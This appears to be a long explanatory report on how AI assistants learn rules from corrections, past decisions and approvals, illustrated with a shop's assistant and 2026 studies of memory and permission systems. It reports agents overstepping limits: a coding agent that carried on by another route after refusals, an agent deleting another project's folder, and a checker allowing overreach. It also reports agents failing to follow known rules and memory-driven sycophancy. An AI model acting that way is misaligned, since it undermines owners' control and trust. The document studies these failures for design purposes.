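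In the last task, one mistake made the whole answer wrong, but that doesn't fully explain the drop. Two cases with four factors each can have at most eight differences of the relevant kind. If GPT-5 had judged each difference as accurately as it did in the second task, and its errors had been independent, it would have got about half of the answers completely right even if every pair had eight differences, but no model got much more than a third.

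These models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher. The models reasoned for longer on the questions they got wrong. In the second task, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens of reasoning for wrong answers and 3,081 for right ones, perhaps because the harder questions took more work. An assistant could use unusually long reasoning as a sign that it should ask the owner.

The researchers worked out the correct answers with a short program that applied their rules perfectly. If the owner has listed the factors and said what each one is for, using such a program would be an even simpler way for the shop to improve on these scores. The language model would then only have to read the customer's message and identify which factors are present.

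The program's decisions would still be only as good as the account of her reasons. Suppose she also refunds regulars because she wants to keep their business. The courier's report shows that the new customer is honest, but it doesn't make them a regular. Under the test's definition, a difference is insignificant if it can be downplayed on one concern, even if it still matters for another. The owner might reasonably disagree, so a model could apply the definition perfectly and still be wrong about her shop.

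The perfect scores on the first task are in some ways more worrying than the low scores on the last. A model that can list every difference between two cases, but often misjudges which ones matter, can nearly always find a reason to depart from a past decision. For now, presumptive standing looks workable only with an approved list of factors and an outside check. Without them, an assistant that finds a difference should ask the owner before departing from her decision.

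## Do agents follow the rules they learn from corrections?

Suppose the assistant does ask, and the owner replies, "You refunded that toaster without a photo of the damage. Get a photo first." This is clearer than any entry in the log because she has put her complaint into words. The assistant still has to work out whether she meant toasters, damaged items or every return, and then remember to ask for a photo next week without a reminder. Experiments from 2026 suggest that agents often fail at both tasks. Making an agent follow its rules more reliably also makes it follow the ones it misunderstood.

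### Remembering a correction without acting on it

In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined about two months of one person's work with coding agents and found 142 cases in which an agent's behaviour conflicted with a correction from the user. They turned 19 of these cases into test tasks with 29 checks in total, such as whether the agent had deleted its temporary files before finishing. The prompts didn't mention the preferences being checked, so an agent had to get them from whatever memory the researchers had built for it from the other 123 cases. The table gives the average for six models.

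| What the agent had | Checks satisfied |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0, a memory system for agents | 42.5% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task, as text | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules, as text | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with explicit conditions, checked during the work | 70.1% |

Even when shown every rule, the agents failed nearly half of the checks. Some repeated a rule in their plans but didn't follow it, and others treated it as less important than finishing the job. Removing the irrelevant rules made no real difference, so they don't explain the failures. The last row combines clearer conditions with checking, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed. The test also covers only one user. The researchers wrote the text rules by hand, so it measures how well agents follow rules, not how well they learn them.

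*Know It, Act on It* (2026) found the same gap in a larger test of 16 systems and 1,000 preferences of invented users. The systems could often recall a preference when asked but did poorly when they had to act on it, especially when it concerned health or emotion. Calling a rule "binding" in a prompt may therefore have little effect. Even if the owner intends the photo rule to hold in every case and the assistant acknowledges it, the assistant may still give a refund to a customer who has a good story but no photo.

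### From a correction to a check

TellOnce is also the name of the software that Zhou and colleagues built to close this gap. It works alongside a coding agent and doesn't retrain the model. After each message from the user, it goes through these steps:

1. A language model looks for a possible correction in the message. If it finds none, the rules stay as they are.
2. The model reads the recent conversation to see what the correction refers to. It notes what the user rejected and what they still accept, and quotes the user's exact words in support.
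3. It decides whether the requirement should last, and where it applies. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" produces no lasting rule, while "in this project, do not add new dependencies" produces a rule for that project. If the scope is still unclear, it stores no rule.
4. It compares the requirement with the existing rules and then reuses, revises, replaces or adds one. "Be detailed this time" leaves a stored preference for concise answers alone, but "from now on, be more detailed" changes it.

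TellOnce needs a supporting quotation for every change to its rules, so it can't learn a rule from an edit made without comment, whereas CIPHER would guess a preference from it. TellOnce's rules are therefore more like instructions than is the rule the assistant drew from entry 2 in the refund log. The user supplies the content of the rule, and the software mostly infers how long it should last and how widely it should apply.

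TellOnce then puts each rule into one of four groups:

- *Checked by a program*, if the rule applies everywhere without exceptions and a computer can measure compliance directly, as with a word limit.
- *Checked by a language model*, if compliance takes interpretation. One example is a rule to preserve comments that explain why a workaround is needed.
- *Guidance only*, if the rule is clear but TellOnce can't produce a reliable check. The agent sees the rule, but nothing tests whether it complied.
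- *Inactive*, if the meaning is ambiguous. The agent never sees the rule.

Before using a check, TellOnce writes three to nine example cases for it. A separate model call labels these cases without seeing the expected answers, and TellOnce adopts the check only if all the labels agree and the check gets every case right. In a separate test on 31 correctly written rules, TellOnce rightly declined to build checks for 19, because the evidence it could observe wouldn't have shown whether the agent had complied. Eight of the other 12 got a check that passed all its cases.

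In later tasks, the checks can run before an action, after the agent produces a file, and before it delivers its reply. A failed check can block the action or send the work back, up to three times per user message. The agent can appeal once per delivery by presenting evidence to a separate reviewer, also a language model. A successful appeal covers only that output and doesn't change the rule.

TellOnce also tells the agent to put the user's current instructions ahead of learned rules. The rules therefore have something close to presumptive standing, since the user can set one aside by saying so, while the agent has to convince a reviewer that it hasn't broken the rule. This works well for a programmer who gives the agent instructions all day. But a shop's assistant mostly talks to customers, so its developer would have to make sure that "the user" meant the owner. Otherwise any customer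 could cancel the photo rule by asking.

### How much checking helps

Zhou and colleagues then tested the whole process with three simulated users and three models. In the learning phase, a language model playing the user corrected the agent whenever it violated a preference on a hidden list. The researchers then froze what each system had learned and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections. Some tasks came from ClawArena, where agents answer questions about a workspace whose files keep changing, and the rest involved planning group trips. The table shows the percentage of answers that violated at least one applicable preference. PGMem, which links memories to a profile of the user, was the best of the rival systems.

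| Tasks and model | No memory | PGMem | TellOnce's relevant rules as text | TellOnce with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8 | 73.6 | 49.8 | 34.7 |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 81.5 | 55.5 | 39.2 |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8 | 88.1 | 84.7 | 68.8 |
| Travel, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5 | 36.5 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Travel, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2 | 15.6 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| Travel, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8 | 32.7 | 17.2 | 14.5 |

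Checking reduced violations by 15 or 16 points for every model on ClawArena, but by less than three points on the travel tasks, where showing the agent well-written rules worked almost as well without checks. Task scores stayed within about 1.6 points of the best rival's. Even with checks, the best model on ClawArena broke a preference in about a third of its answers.

TellOnce could also learn from feedback about how to do the work better. After 60 programming tasks with such feedback, GPT-5.6 Sol's first attempts at 49 new tasks scored 38.6, compared with 37.0 without memory. Its final versions, produced after more conversation with the simulated user, scored 68.2 with memory and 62.8 without. GPT-5.6 Luna's final versions gained only 0.6 points from memory.

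### One user at work and at home

A programmer's rule about temporary files probably holds for most of their projects, but preferences about how an assistant should behave towards someone vary more. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents MemPABench, a benchmark that tests whether a personal assistant can learn such preferences. It has four simulated users, modelled on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office* and then anonymised. Each user has 14 preferences, such as how much the assistant should explain and whether it should act without asking, and each preference has one setting for work and one for personal life.

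The assistant has 99 sessions with each user, covering four months. The users never name the setting they want and only react to what the assistant does. In five of the sessions, something goes wrong and the user changes a preference. Afterwards, the assistant has to choose a setting in new situations. Li and colleagues tested four language models with each kind of memory, and the table gives the averages.

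| Memory | Correct setting | Correct both at work and at home, where the two differ | Correct both before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Search over past messages | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
| MemOS | 50.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% |
| A summary file the assistant reads in full | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |

Random choice would get 45.2% of the settings right, so the three systems that search their memories added almost nothing. Li and colleagues found that the searches returned a relevant preference in only 7 of 334 cases, compared with 60 of 111 for the summary file. The searches mostly returned the topics of earlier sessions. In one case, a user had objected to a reminder that the assistant sent unprompted. A search of the stored messages returned the reminder but not the objection, and the assistant chose to be just as forward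 again. The shop's assistant could make the same mistake if it searched for "toaster" and found the refund but not the complaint about the photo.

The summary file did better overall but was worse at keeping work and personal settings separate. In 26.9% of the pairs where a user's work and personal settings differed, the assistant used one context's setting in the other. For example, one user asked it in a personal session to handle one task at a time. The file recorded this under a general heading, and three of the four models then followed it at work, where the user wanted something else. The settings differed in only 18 pairs across the four users, so the drop from 21.8% to 14.4% is weaker evidence than this example, which shows how the mistake happens.

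Li and colleagues also told the assistant the correct setting outright. It then chose correctly almost every time but didn't always follow its choice. For five settings, including short answers and hidden reasoning, only 60% of the correct choices led to behaviour that matched the setting well. One assistant chose to hide its reasoning but then gave three reasons under the heading "Why that day:".

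These measurements are possible because the researchers wrote the simulated users' preferences. They know when an assistant has misread a preference, and they can test every system on the same change in preferences. But the simulated users are unusually easy to learn from. In a sample of sessions, human annotators judged that 99.3% of their reactions conveyed the intended preference, whereas a real user might sigh and fix the problem herself. The simulated users also change their minds only on schedule, while people in the kidney experiments sometimes gave different answers to the same question within two weeks.

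Zhou and colleagues tested their kind of simulated user at 790 points in five real researchers' past conversations with agents. The simulated user objected at 95% of the points where the researcher had objected and stayed quiet at 94% of the others, but it identified the preference behind the objection only 67% of the time. So scores from these simulated users are better for comparing systems than for predicting how often an assistant will annoy someone. A simulated user also can't show whether a real person would want an agent's learned rule enforced after seeing it.

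### Memories applied where they do not belong

In the shop, carrying a rule into the wrong context could annoy a customer or cost them money. Two benchmarks measure similar mistakes in writing and conversation. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models the stored preferences of invented users and asked for formal messages, such as a letter to a tax official. Bold type might be fine in such a letter, but jokes would not be. One of the resulting loan applications greeted the bank's loan officer as "Financial Wizard". Every model could list the preferences perfectly, but GPT-5.2 still applied 41% of those it should have left out, and Gemini 3 Pro applied 86%.

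Yoon and colleagues conclude that models treat preferences as "globally enforceable rules", and that models more likely to follow suitable preferences are also more likely to apply unsuitable ones. The second claim fits the full set of ten models better than it fits the four largest, which all followed between 87% and 89% of suitable preferences but had misapplication rates ranging from 41% to 86%. Instructing Gemini 3 Pro to use preferences only where appropriate cut its misapplication rate from 86% to 13% and lowered its rate of following suitable preferences by only four points. It could evidently recognise most of the unsuitable preferences but didn't do so unprompted. With the same instruction, DeepSeek V3.2's misapplication rate was 41%.

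*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for two dangers of long-term memory. The first is leakage, where a memory from one part of someone's life distorts an answer about another. The second is sycophancy, where a stored belief leads the model to agree with the user on a question that calls for a neutral answer. For example, if the shop's assistant had noted that the owner blames couriers for most damage, it might blame the courier when she asks what the evidence shows.

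The median model failed on 53% of the leakage cases and 97.8% of the sycophancy cases. These figures don't measure how often memory causes problems in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for cases that made models fail and counted a case as a failure if any one of three answers was bad. The tests covered only chat, and the models in both benchmarks are now about a year old or older.

In PersistBench, Pulipaka and colleagues tried showing models only the memories that closely matched the question. Making the matching stricter reduced leakage from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but the models then failed to use helpful memories in 97% of the cases that needed them, up from 20%. Using a second language model to choose the memories reduced leakage to 31% and raised missed helpful memories from 19% to 27%, but barely affected sycophancy.

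### Waiting for more evidence

Some systems try to avoid bad rules by basing each rule's influence on how well users' behaviour supports it. *PowerLens* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes software that manages a phone's battery and learns from users' overrides of its settings. It turns a pattern of overrides into a lasting rule only as its confidence in the pattern grows, which took three to five days in tests. A setting the user has just changed by hand takes priority over any learned rule. *PEAM* (2026), which adjusts a phone's network settings, raises or lowers its confidence in a rule each time the user accepts or rejects what the rule recommends. If confidence falls too far, it excludes the rule permanently, which works well for removing wrong guesses but poorly when a user might return to an earlier preference.

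*Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes HiPS, a system that sorts an agent's rules into three levels by the evidence for them. A new rule starts as *tentative*, and the agent doesn't see it. It becomes *supported* after at least one round of evidence in its favour, and *established* after several. The system starts with five supported rules, all about how the agent should organise its memory of a user. Under one of them, the agent marks a contradicted entry as out of date, gives a reason and keeps both versions. HiPS's good results with these memory rules don't show that the same levels would work for rules about refunds.

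HiPS moves rules between levels partly by asking a language model to compare successful and unsuccessful runs, and partly with a score for how well following a rule $r$ predicts a correct answer:

$$PG(r) = \left|\,P(\text{correct} \mid r \text{ followed}) - P(\text{correct} \mid r \text{ not followed})\,\right|.$$

A rule moves up if the score exceeds 0.1 and down if it falls below 0.02. As written, the formula ignores whether the difference is good or bad, so a rule that made answers much worse would also move up unless the language model caught it.

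Han and colleagues handle another problem more carefully. Training rewards the agent for following its rules as well as for answering correctly, so a rule could appear to succeed just because the agent obeyed it. HiPS therefore chooses which runs to learn from based only on whether their answers were correct, but a shop couldn't do this for refunds because it has no answer key for them.

HiPS also makes a rule universal if at least 60% of the users who have personal rules share it. This is a reasonable test of scope because it depends on different people sharing the rule. Repetition by one person is a weaker test. Ten corrections about photos of broken toasters make it very likely that the owner wants them, but show little about whether the owner wants photos of unopened books.

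Commercial products already use similar methods. In April 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, added learned rules to Bugbot, its code reviewer. Zhao's *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* explains that Bugbot draws candidate rules from programmers' reactions and comments, and tests them on later code. According to Cursor's *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support*, Bugbot automatically promotes candidates that gather support and disables rules that stop being useful. Users can edit or delete the rules. They had turned the feature on in more than 110,000 code repositories, producing over 44,000 rules. Cursor gives no figures on whether the rules improve reviews. In a forum post, *API or Git-based workflow to promote Bugbot learned rules into repository rules*, one customer asked that a person approve each rule before it takes effect, and that each rule link to the comments behind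 it.

### Enforcing a rule with the wrong scope

TellOnce's checks clearly reduce the number of forgotten corrections. Its main results can't show how often it applies a rule too widely, because the violation rate counts only the preferences that apply to a task. Following a rule where it didn't belong wouldn't raise that rate unless it broke another preference. The stable task scores suggest that this didn't do much damage, but the tasks weren't designed to detect it.

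Zhou and colleagues separately tested how well TellOnce identifies an instruction's scope. They wrote 192 instructions that varied in how long they should last and where they should apply. TellOnce stored none of the 48 that concerned only the current task, and none of the 24 that left unclear when the rule should apply. It stored 113 of the 120 that should have lasted, but judges agreed that it had preserved the full meaning of only 105. That is a good result, although the researchers had written most of the instructions to make their scope clear, unlike "Get a photo first".

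TellOnce's tests of its own checks wouldn't catch a misreading of the owner's words. They compare a check with the stored rule, so if TellOnce had stored "get a photo before any refund", a check that required photos of unopened books would pass. An appeal wouldn't help either, because the agent can dispute whether it broke the rule but can't get the rule changed.

Choosing which rules apply also gets harder as they accumulate. With 47 rules in the library, 85% of the rules TellOnce selected for a task were relevant, and it found 93% of the relevant rules. With 497, those figures were 70% and 80%. The model that runs a check can still decide that a rule doesn't apply, which should catch some of the irrelevant selections.

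If the assistant only reads the misinterpreted photo rule, it will forget it fairly often, and some customers with unopened books will get refunds without sending a photo. A check that enforces the rule would make all of them send one. Consistent mistakes are easier to notice, and one more correction from the owner could narrow the rule. A programmer would probably correct a mistake like this the same day, because they see what the agent produces, but the shop's owner might not find out until a customer complained.

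*HabitusMem* (2026) stores the scope of each belief in a separate field, next to the belief's evidence and current status. If a user orders oat milk for one delivery, the record applies only to that delivery, so the assistant won't keep buying it. The assistant can still misread the scope, but the field gives the owner a short phrase to review. She can easily change "any refund" to "damaged items" if someone shows it to her before the check goes live.

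## Can earlier approvals authorise later actions?

The photo rule is about how the assistant should handle a refund, but some rules are about whether it may act at all. Suppose the shop's owner makes the assistant ask before it pays anyone or emails a group of customers. After three months, the log contains 40 requests to pay for return postage, all of which she approved, and one request to email every customer about a sale, which she refused. The assistant could treat the 40 approvals as permission to pay for postage without asking her.

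Permission is a special case because one of the two possible mistakes is harder to undo. An assistant that wrongly extends a "yes" spends the owner's money before she hears about it, whereas one that wrongly extends a "no" holds back, and she can usually still say yes later. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes the same imbalance in software that sorts an agent's tools by risk. A dangerous tool labelled harmless may escape the user's rules, while a harmless tool labelled dangerous usually causes only an unnecessary question or block.

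Evidence that someone would agree to an action is not the same as their agreement, which is a good reason to give past refusals more weight than past approvals. An AI could treat past refusals as binding by default and past approvals only as advice.

### When a refusal does harm

Delay can sometimes cause harm. Suppose a manufacturer tells the shop late one night that a kettle it sold can catch fire. If the assistant takes the owner's refusal of the sale email to cover all mass emails, and doesn't ask again, people will go on using the kettle. The assistant should ring the owner about the kettle despite her earlier refusal, though that refusal may be a reason not to send a warning email without her agreement.

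A refusal can also harm someone who had no part in it. If the assistant withholds a payment, the customer has to wait for the money, and she can't reverse the refusal or even see it.

Repeated refusals can end a job altogether. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker, itself a language model, that reviews the coding agent's riskier actions in place of the user. A wrong block usually leads to only one retry, because Claude looks for another way to do the task. But after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude stops and asks the user, or the run ends if no user is available. Ending the run is worse for a payment due at midnight, which will be late, than for a coding job that someone can restart in the morning.

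When the assistant wrongly extends a refusal, the mistake is also harder to notice. A mistaken payment appears on the bank statement, but the owner won't see the requests the assistant decided not to make unless it keeps a list of them and shows it to the owner.

The scope of a refusal can be unclear too. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. One interviewee had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. After a while it stopped asking and carried on by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether that route complied with the refusals. "No" might have meant "don't read my password file" or "don't do anything that needs my password". Salerno and colleagues want tools to let users specify which they mean.

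It is cautious for an AI to read an approval narrowly, but it can be reckless to read a refusal the same way. For example, if the owner won't let the assistant email every customer about a sale and it texts them all instead, it has followed her literal words but still done what she was trying to prevent.

### Predicting the next answer

Some researchers want assistants to learn from people's answers and then grant permission on their behalf. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about sharing data with tools such as a travel booking service. For each piece of data, they could choose "always", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never". In a quarter of the questions, the assistant also requested data that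 the task didn't need.

The researchers then tried to predict each person's answers by giving a language model, o3-mini, that person's earlier answers and personal details such as age and attitude to privacy. They also gave it confident predictions from a second program, based on people who had answered similarly. The test covered 7,563 decisions by 181 people.

| Earlier questions the model could use | Accuracy | Share of refusals it wrongly granted | Share of approvals it wrongly denied |
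|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% | 34.3% |
| 1–4 | 77.7% | 25.4% | 20.9% |
| 2–8 | 82.1% | 21.2% | 16.4% |
| 4–16 | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

The model was right more often than the 69% it would have scored by approving everything, so it clearly learned something. But the first few answers helped it much more with approvals than with refusals, cutting wrong denials by 13 points and wrong grants by only five.

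Accuracy also gives a leaked passport number and a needless refusal the same weight. Wu and colleagues suggest that a real system should make fewer decisions automatically so that it wrongly approves fewer requests. When the model acted only on its most confident predictions, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, or about one error in 18 decisions, but it decided only 25.9% of requests and left the rest to the user.

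The model erred most where people disagreed with one another. When people were willing to share payment details, it wrongly classified them as unwilling 87.5% of the time. When they were unwilling to share their employment details or travel history, it wrongly classified them as willing 28.6% of the time.

Wu and colleagues also counted only "always" and "never" answers in their test, leaving out the answers that matter most here, in which people asked to be consulted again. When a task needed the data, people on average chose "always" for 34% of requests and "never" for 11%, so more than half the time they told the assistant to ask again. The model therefore predicts the standing answers of people who were willing to give one. An assistant that treated "yes, but ask me next time" as permission for later requests would be disobeying the instruction to ask.

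Some of the standing answers were based on mistakes, which an AI that predicted people's answers perfectly would repeat. When people wrongly believed that a task needed a piece of data, they agreed to share it 78% of the time, and in 30% of cases they said "always".

### What people approve when an agent asks

Yan's experiment tested whether people do better by setting rules in advance. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of email and travel. It attempted 18 actions. Eleven were part of what the user had asked for, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven, which Yan calls *overreach*, went beyond the request. They included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading the user's private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

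One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and sent the rest, including all seven overreach actions, to the user. The third group first set four standing rules, covering spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

| Design | Overreach blocked | Questions per person | Overreach approved when the assistant asked |
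|---|---|---|---|
| User decides every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| Model decides what to ask about | 53.9% | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| User sets standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, the standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than deciding every action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model's review, but that difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

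The rules mostly failed because people had left the decisions open. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and only 10 were "allow". Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 by hand when the assistant asked. "Never" rules also blocked 11 actions that the user's tasks required. For example, a ban on deleting things also covered a duplicate itinerary that the assistant was supposed to remove.

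It isn't clear why people who had set rules approved so much more. Some of the gap in the last column exists because "never" rules blocked actions that the people who set them would have refused anyway, so those refusals are missing from the column. That can't explain why more overreach went ahead in total. People may have felt that setting the rules had already dealt with the danger, but the experiment didn't test this.

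The changes of mind are the most troubling result for anyone who wants to learn from approvals. Before the simulated day began, participants had said what they would want in similar situations. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never" but later set an "ask" rule, and the assistant then asked about the action. Participants approved the action in 24 of those cases. The details may have reassured them, or they may have wanted to get on with the task. They spent an average of nine seconds on each question.

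The design of the questions also changed the answers. When the assistant asked to read private messages, 12 of the 34 people who decided on each action agreed, compared with 17 of the 23 who had set an "ask" rule. A program that learned from the second group's log would infer that most people don't mind an assistant reading their messages.

The day was simulated and nobody could lose real money, so people may have been more relaxed than usual. Yan also assigned some late recruits only to the standing-rules group, though the result was similar among those recruited earlier.

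Software practitioners describe something similar in their daily work. Of the 107 who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee noticed that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring". Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline, and that a system shouldn't treat them as a stable preference. The participants were volunteers describing their own habits, and they probably understated how often they click without reading.

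Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% the company reported earlier. The high rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they evidently read some of what it shows them. An approved plan is therefore better evidence of what someone wants than an approved command.

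Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used these results to argue for replacing most prompts with its own automatic checker, and the testers had no project of their own to protect. Even so, the decline is a problem for any system that turns repeated approvals into a rule, because the last approvals before it adopts the rule are the ones people have read least carefully.

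### How coding agents save an approval

Current coding agents let users turn an approval into a rule, but only if the user chooses to. When Claude Code asks for permission, the user can answer "don't ask again". According to Anthropic's documentation, for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) this permanently allows that command in that project directory. For file edits, it lasts only until the end of the session. According to a later version of the documentation, Claude Code offers a lasting approval only when the prompt can show everything the approval would allow.

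According to OpenAI, Codex asks before actions such as using the network or running commands outside a trusted set. If the user adds a command to the allow list, Codex saves it to a rules file so that it can skip the question in future. OpenAI's documentation places this file in the user's own settings, not the current project's, so the approval can carry over to other projects. Codex may also suggest a rule that covers every command beginning with the same words. OpenAI tells users to review these suggestions carefully, and its *Auto-review* recommends precise openings such as "cargo test", which runs a program's tests.

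These saved approvals are closer to stated instructions than to inferred rules, because a person has agreed to a rule and not just to an action. But they can cover far more than the person had in mind. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command, and another 43% with rules that allow nearly as much, such as one that allows any Python code. Someone who allows Python because they are tired of approving a harmless script has also allowed scripts that delete their files.

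Claude Code already treats permissions and prohibitions differently. In auto mode, it ignores the broadest "allow" rules and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. Anthropic says that rules denying an action apply in every mode, including the one that skips permission prompts.

A model can also overextend an approval that nobody saved. In one of Anthropic's tests, the automatic checker wrongly allowed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the mistakes Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but accepted something in the conversation as consent, such as the user's earlier approval of a similar action. Anthropic comments that "one approval isn't a pattern", and the evidence from Yan and the paid testers suggests that even a pattern of approvals may not amount to consent.

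### Approvals with limits

If people are going to reuse approvals, it helps to record what each one covered. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, describe ConLeash, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. It handles each action in four steps:

1. A language model describes the action by where the information comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the tool does with it, such as reading, writing or deleting.
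2. If the action breaks a prohibition that the user has stated, such as "never send files outside this project to external recipients", ConLeash blocks it. No approval can override this.
3. If an earlier approval covers the action, ConLeash lets it go ahead without a question.
4. Otherwise, ConLeash asks the user. It offers approvals of different widths, such as one file, its folder or a larger part of the project, and stores the user's choice.

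The third step has an exact definition. Let $l_i$ be the source of the information, $l_o$ its destination, $\tau$ its sensitivity and $E$ the set of things the tool does. The symbol $\sqsubseteq$ means "is no broader than", and the marks on the right-hand terms refer to the earlier approval. The approval covers the new action only if

$$l_i \sqsubseteq l_i', \qquad l_o \sqsubseteq l_o', \qquad \tau \sqsubseteq \tau' \qquad \text{and} \qquad E \sqsubseteq E'.$$

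This is close to a fortiori constraint, with risk in place of reasons. A past "yes" applies only if the new action is no riskier in any of the four respects. If the user lets the agent search a sales folder for prices, it can search there again, but it must ask again before searching the whole home directory. ConLeash also tracks sensitive information when the agent transforms it. If the agent compresses a private file and tries to email the result, a ban on sending private files still applies, even if the user had separately approved compressing files and sending emails.

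The researchers replayed 50 real sessions from six developers and identified 291 actions that went beyond what the user had already approved. ConLeash caught 278. Approving a whole tool, which is what "always allow" usually means, caught none. Claude Code's auto mode caught six, because it judges whether an action is dangerous in itself and doesn't track what the user has agreed to. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another project, and auto mode allowed it as an ordinary file operation. The researchers used ConLeash's own definition of a limit to identify the 291 actions, so the comparison favours it, and the developers might not have minded all of them.

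In a study, 16 participants chose a lasting approval in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary prompts. Li and colleagues count this as a safety gain because each approval had limits and ConLeash asked again when the agent reached them. However, 13 of the 16 had said that they normally use "always allow" just to get rid of prompts, and some may have picked a broad option for the same reason. Choosing from a menu also doesn't guarantee that people understand their choice, as the pilot study of memory previews found.

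ConLeash can't express a time limit such as "allow for today", so an approval that made sense during the Christmas rush would still apply in March. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes permissions that expire. An agent would normally hold only a small set of permissions. It could borrow others for a task, within limits set by its owner, until the loan ended or it used up a budget. The paper gives the example of a coding assistant that has to summarise the open issues in one software project. The assistant needs two read-only tools, but a common type of access key would give it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the user can reach.

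In this scheme, each repeated request for a permission increases the penalty to the agent for the next one. Other systems instead grow more confident in a rule each time a user goes along with it. If the agent keeps needing the same permission for good reasons, the owner is asked to decide whether to make it permanent, so repetition alone never gives the agent authority.

An agent that has read a private file keeps the contents in its working memory after the permission expires. Parkinson and colleagues would therefore keep counting expired permissions until the session ends. An agent that had read private data and handled material from an untrusted source couldn't then gain permission to send information out. The scheme is still a proposal, and its designers don't know how well it would work or whether agents would respond sensibly to the prices.

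The shop could use a simple version now. The owner could approve return postage of up to £10 until the end of January, and the assistant would ask again in February. Her refusal to let it email every customer could expire on the same day. The assistant could then ask about the next email, but it still couldn't send it without her approval.

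## When should an inferred rule give way?

A permission with an end date stops on that date, but most inferred rules have no end date and stay in force until something conflicts with them. The easiest conflict to resolve is with a clear new instruction. Suppose the shop's owner has refused every undamaged, expensive return for a year, and today she tells the assistant to refund a regular customer for a £300 mixer. The assistant should give the refund, because its rule was a guess about what she wanted and she has now told it. TellOnce also gives current instructions priority over the rules it learns.

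The conflict is harder to resolve when the instruction is old or vague, or when the owner has since acted as though she never gave it. Commercial law has long dealt with this problem because businesses often depart from the contracts they sign.

### Words and conduct

The Uniform Commercial Code is a model law that US states have adopted, with some variations, for sales of goods and other commercial deals. Section 1-303 covers how courts should use the parties' conduct to work out what they agreed. It deals with three kinds of conduct:

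- A *course of performance* is how the parties have behaved under the current contract. Under New York's version, in the New York State Senate's *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade*, it exists only if the contract involves repeated performance and the other party knew about the conduct, had a chance to object and accepted it.
- A *course of dealing* is how the same parties behaved in earlier transactions.
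- A *usage of trade* is what people in that line of business regularly do.

Course of performance, course of dealing and usage of trade can all explain, supplement or qualify the terms of a contract, according to Justia's *2025 California Code* (2025). Courts must read the terms and the conduct as consistent whenever that is reasonable. When it isn't, express terms take priority, followed by course of performance, course of dealing and usage of trade, according to the West Virginia Legislature's *Course of performance, course of dealing, and usage of trade*.

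In the shop, the owner's instruction to get a photo before a refund is like an express term. The refunds she has watched the assistant give since then are like a course of performance. Her decisions before she started using the assistant, including entry 2, are more like a course of dealing and rank third, just above what other shops do.

The condition about knowledge matters most for an assistant whose own past decisions become part of the record. If the assistant refused 90 customers and the owner never saw the refusals, her silence does not count as acceptance.

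*Nanakuli v. Shell* shows how much conduct can add to a written term. Nanakuli, a paving company in Hawaii, bought asphalt from Shell at Shell's posted price at the time of delivery. When Shell raised the price sharply, Nanakuli argued that Shell had to honour the old price for jobs Nanakuli had already bid on, a practice called price protection. Shell had raised its prices only twice before under the contract and had given price protection both times. According to Casebriefs, a study site for law students, one instance can't establish a course of performance, but the jury could find that these two did. Price protection was also common in the trade. In 1981, a federal appeals court restored the jury's verdict for Nanakuli, although the contract's wording seemed to favour Shell.

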